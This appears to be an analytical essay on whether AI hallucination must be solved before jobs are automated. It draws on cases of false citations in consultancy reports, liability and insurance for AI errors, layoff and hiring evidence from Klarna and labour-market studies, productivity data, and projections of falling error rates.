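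KPMG's October 2025 report was about how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, investigated the report and found that only five of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 had altered titles or other false details but seemed to refer to something real. Unsupported claims were the bigger problem. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* matched 33 citations to a likely source and judged that 14 of those sources did not support what KPMG had written. For example, KPMG claimed that a Japanese railway used AI agents, but cited a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. For a similar claim about a Dutch telecoms company, it cited a source in which the agents were human.

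GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the organisations concerned confirmed some of them. In statements to the Financial Times, the bank UBS, Transport for London, Switzerland's national railway and Britain's National Health Service each disputed KPMG's account of how they used AI, and KPMG withdrew the report, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. A spokesperson told Going Concern, an accounting news site, that KPMG expects its staff to validate content and verify sources, but GPTZero suspects that nobody did so for this report.

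Outsiders exposed the errors in both cases, and in KPMG's case this happened months after publication. Deloitte's client could demand its money back, but KPMG had published its report itself and had no client to refund. If outsiders discover only one harmful error in five, and the firm pays in full for each of those, it pays for only a fifth of the harm. A firm that checks only as much as its own costs justify will then check too little, which is a good argument for requiring firms to review their work as well as making them pay for harm.

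### Whether the risk can be priced

The rules for court filings are the best evidence for the view that liability will keep a reviewer in place whatever the error rate. Florida lawyers and English solicitors have to verify citations however good the model is. An insurer might reimburse a client's loss, but the lawyer would still have to serve any suspension. A district court in Florida suspended a lawyer for a year in 2024, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. The risk of suspension gives lawyers good reason to look up citations even if the expected fine is trivial.

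But most office work never reaches a court, and firms already insure against employees' mistakes. Suppose a company sends 10,000 letters, 1% contain an error, and one error in 50 leads to a $5,000 claim. The company can expect two claims costing $10,000 in total, or $1 a letter. If the error rate might be anywhere from 1% to 4%, the expected cost is between $1 and $4 a letter, and an insurer will probably charge for the uncertainty. The company can narrow the range by checking a sample of its letters each time it changes models.

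Insurers have begun to treat these risks separately. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such cover requires an estimate of how well the system should perform, so measured error rates help make the risk insurable. Other insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies typically cover harms such as defamation, so a company whose policy has the exclusion could be uninsured against a claim like the Munich publisher's. Professional advice usually comes under a different policy, and a firm would need to know whether that policy covers work nobody reviewed.

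Insurers also have to allow for thousands of claims arising from the same error in one model. A cap on liability makes each claim easier to insure but leaves the client with any loss above the cap. Deloitte's letters to the Australian government carried a notice that a statutory scheme limits the firm's liability.

For customer service and routine correspondence, liability looks more like a cost that companies can estimate than a barrier to automation. For court filings, a person will have to answer for the citations until the rules change, and better models won't automatically change the rules. Much professional work falls between the two, and there, whether a regulator lets firms review only a sample of the output may matter more than a further drop in the error rate. If the SRA accepted checking one letter in 25 as "appropriate human review" of routine AI-written correspondence, a firm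 that now reads every letter could cut its reading by 96% without a better model.

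## Whether work is being replaced anyway, and how fast

A firm that checks only one in 25 of the letters a model writes still has someone responsible for all of them, but it needs far fewer people to read them. Employers can therefore cut jobs before developers solve hallucination. If they are already doing so, the strictest form of the prerequisite claim, that workers keep their jobs until hallucination is solved, is false. The weaker claim, that somebody has to review the output, could still be true.

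### What employers have done in four fields

Customer service has gone furthest towards automation, and the usual example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) describes hundreds of layoffs after Klarna introduced AI, and its Polish title puts the number at 700. Klarna used the same number in February 2024, when it claimed that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, but that claim was about the amount of work done, not layoffs.

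In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had cut its headcount by about 40%, according to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026). He attributed the cut partly to investment in AI and partly to a hiring freeze, in which the company did not replace people who left. If 15% of a company's staff leave each year, a freeze alone shrinks it by 39% in three years. The two causes overlap, though, because a company can freeze hiring more easily if a chatbot is answering its customers.

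Klarna then found that it needed experts for complicated cases, Chum reports. This is the clearest example of a firm partly reversing course, and it fits Karpathy's prediction that some companies would replace workers and then rehire. But a shortage of expertise is a different problem from false answers, since a chatbot that never stated a falsehood might still be unable to settle a disputed refund. Klarna's US purchase volume rose 24% in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026), so its customers have not deserted it, but this is little evidence about the quality of its service.

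L'Oréal has kept its customer service advisers, and uses AI both to assist them and to handle some questions in their place. To issue a discount code, an adviser used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes, and now types a prompt. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the AI tools cut the time spent handling a case by 64%. Customers of two of the company's brands can also use AI to track orders and get answers.

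In software, companies have mostly given developers tools, and developers remain responsible for reviewing the code. The effect on hiring is unclear. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites one study in which adopting the coding assistant Copilot was associated with more hiring of entry-level engineers, and another in which firms that adopted AI hired junior staff more slowly. The paper is itself an example of how work changes. AI agents wrote the analysis code, searched the literature and drafted text, and the two researchers took responsibility for the result. The researchers may have had less reason to hire an assistant, even if nobody lost a job.

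Translators have worked with imperfect machines for longer than most professions. In post-editing, a person corrects a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. The reviewer still has to know both languages, but an agency needs fewer translators if each can finish more pages. Some customers skip the reviewer when they only need the gist. These practices began before ChatGPT, so it is hard to separate the effect of language models on translators' jobs from that of older software.

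Legal and financial firms have the strongest reasons to keep a reviewer, because a false citation can bring sanctions and a bad audit or valuation can be very expensive. But penalties like Deloitte's partial refund give a firm more reason to check its AI-assisted work than to stop using AI.

Customer service alone refutes the strictest claim, since companies let chatbots that can hallucinate answer customers directly and employ fewer people as a result. In the other three fields, firms are more likely to keep their reviewers and hire fewer people to write first drafts.

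### How one reviewer can replace several writers

In the earlier example, reviewing a memo took a quarter as long as writing one, and the reviewer sent back 16 of every 100 for a person to rewrite. The number of people the firm needs is

old staff × (review time ÷ writing time + share rewritten) × growth in demand

If demand stays the same, a firm with 100 writers needs 100 × (0.25 + 0.16), or 41 people. That eliminates 59 jobs even though a person still reviews every memo.

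The firm would keep all 100 people if clients ordered 2.44 times as many memos. They might order more because the cost of a memo has fallen from $400 to $174 ($10 for the model, $100 for review and an average of $64 for rewriting). If the firm passed on the whole saving, that many memos would cost clients about 6% more in total than they spent before. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that making workers more productive can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

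Radiology may be a case where demand rose enough to offset the time AI saves. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, says that hospitals want more radiologists now that AI helps each of them read more scans. Customer service probably works differently, because few shoppers will ask for more discount codes just because L'Oréal can issue them faster. If the number of cases stayed the same, a 64% cut in handling time would leave advisers with 36 hours of work for every 100 they had before. They would need almost three times as many cases to all stay busy.

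A firm can shrink from 100 people to 41 without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing those who leave. The people who lose out are then applicants who never get an offer.

### 1.5 million missing jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, found this pattern across American white-collar work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) says the researchers extended the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 and compared it with actual employment. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. The gap of 1.5 million exists mostly because employers didn't hire people, rather than because they laid them off.

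The size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. But white-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers list AI as only one possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree. The timing is a reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023, and few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then. An earlier summary, the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026), dates the decline in finance, information and professional services even earlier, to late 2022.

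Employers' own explanations for layoffs don't help much in judging whether AI is replacing work. Mihov thinks large technology companies are using AI as an excuse for layoffs, and that they hired too many people during and after the pandemic. He says an executive at one such company told him privately that the layoffs were "right-sizing".

The report's figures on job advertisements point more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is fairly small. If the average share were 20%, for example, it would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

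### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on beginners. They used ADP payroll records from a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total, and divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

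Older workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, total employment grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The gap among young workers comes mainly from hiring. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, which suggests that firms were not dismissing them to make room for AI.

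The declines also depend on how people use AI. The researchers used data on conversations with Claude to separate uses that substitute for a person's work from uses that support it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations with a high share of substitutive uses, but there was no similar pattern for supportive ones. Even when Claude substitutes for a person's work, a senior colleague may check everything it returns. The researchers suggest that AI may be taking over the checkable, process-heavy tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. If so, beginners' prospects may depend more on how easily AI's work can be checked than on how often it hallucinates.

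The evidence that AI is the cause is weaker than the 19% figure suggests. In a related comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed ones. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts this gap to nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to eight, which could be due to chance. The adjustment for degrees may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

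Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in government data and in earlier recessions. They measured how far young workers' employment fell in exposed industries compared with other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. Converted to percentages, the results are:

| Period | Relative fall for young workers in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | 15% |
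| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 18% |
| About 2022 to the end of 2025 | 16% |

Language models can't explain the first two falls. Employers seem to hire fewer beginners for this kind of work whenever they become cautious, so a fall of this shape is not proof that AI caused it. In the earlier recessions, though, exposed industries lost older workers too, while the recent estimate for older workers is slightly positive. A second government dataset gives a relative fall of 12% by one method and only 2% by another.

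### Studies that find little or no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked large Danish surveys about AI use to official records of earnings and hours, and compared how earnings and hours changed when workers and workplaces adopted chatbots. The 2025 version of their study covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support specialists. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, as FlowingData (2025) reports.

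The newer version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reaches the same result. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers said they benefited. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers could rule out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%. Employers had instead reorganised tasks, and the new tasks included overseeing AI. This is good evidence that firms can adopt a technology widely without cutting work, at least at first. But the two-year mark fell in late 2024, before agents could do much on their own.

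In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a study for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels use industry data and instead associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. The result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

Reviewers of this research disagree about whether AI is harming young workers. Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, while *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, says that AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties. The second view seems more likely, because the payroll gap has kept widening and is concentrated where AI substitutes for people. Nobody has shown how much of this difficulty is due to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve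 economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, and think most of the transition is still to come.

### Productivity

If firms were replacing labour on a large scale, the economy should produce more per hour worked. American productivity has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, compared with 1.3% from 2013 to 2019, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. But Carollo and colleagues think the faster growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

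Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly. In November 2026, he called the signs "debatable and not large" (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). That July, he had told 冯 that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. By his figures, productivity rose about 2.1% a year in that period, or roughly 14% in total.

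A small average can hide large changes at a few companies. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to get substantial gains from AI. Most have not used it on a large scale, and some have become less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use it. Managers may also overestimate the gains. In an Atlanta Fed survey reported by Fortune (2026), about 750 executives perceived larger improvements than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed explains the difference by saying that the output will come later.

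Hiring driven by the AI boom may also mask some of the job losses AI causes. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimated that spending on data centres and the accompanying rise in share prices have together lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. Some of those jobs went to builders and shop workers, so a steady unemployment rate is weak evidence that office workers' jobs are safe.

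### Fast enough for whom

Whether AI is improving fast enough depends on what error rate someone needs and by when. In the memo example, where each mistake costs $20,000, the model's error rate would have to fall from 20% to about 5% for its unreviewed work to cost no more than a person's. It would have to fall below 0.64% for the firm to save money by dropping the reviewer.

The next table shows how long each would take if the trends researchers have measured continue at the same pace and the firm's memos improve as fast as the test results.

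| What researchers measured | Pace | Wait for 5% | Wait for 0.64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task an agent can finish | Doubles every 3.6 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Failures on short computer tasks | Halve about every 7 months | 15 months | 3 years |
| Wrong answers to hard factual questions | Halve about every year | 2 years | 5 years |
| Reliability on general assistant tasks | Barely changed in two years | No date | No date |

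The first row uses the half-life model. With the alternative curve, at *k* = 0.6, the waits are 13 and 31 months. The second row uses scores from *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, the best models succeeded about 30% of the time in July 2025, and recent ones about 75% by June 2026. But researchers have since released a version whose typical task takes a person 1.6 hours instead of two minutes, and the best agent they tested completed only 20.6% of it. A firm that gives its agents longer assignments may therefore see its error rate rise again.

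AI agents are also much worse at some kinds of work than at the memos. When the Center for AI Safety tested agents on freelance projects in July, the best agent's work still fell short on 84% of them.

If the trend in factual errors continued, the model's error rate would fall to 5% by the end of 2028 and to 0.64% by the end of 2031. A company making a three-year plan in December 2026 could therefore plan to hire fewer writers, but it should budget for reviewers through the end of 2029. If the reliability trend is the better guide, it shouldn't count on needing fewer of either.

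Forecasts that AI will match human experts run from 2027 to about mid-century. None of these dates requires hallucination to reach zero, because an AI that only matched an expert would still make mistakes, at a rate of 3% in this example. AI would reach that rate in about ten months on the trend in task length, and in almost three years on the trend in factual errors. The measured trends are therefore compatible with a date in 2027 only if the fastest of them applies to professional work. A mid-century date is compatible with much slower progress. Even if factual errors took four years to halve instead of one, the model would get below 0.64% in about 2046.

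The effect on workers depends partly on how quickly they can move to other jobs. Clark is betting that AI will gain economically useful abilities faster than people can find new advantages over it, but there is a benchmark only for the speed of AI's progress. In *Workforce in motion*, the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. But only about one in seven of the workers who may need to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certification.
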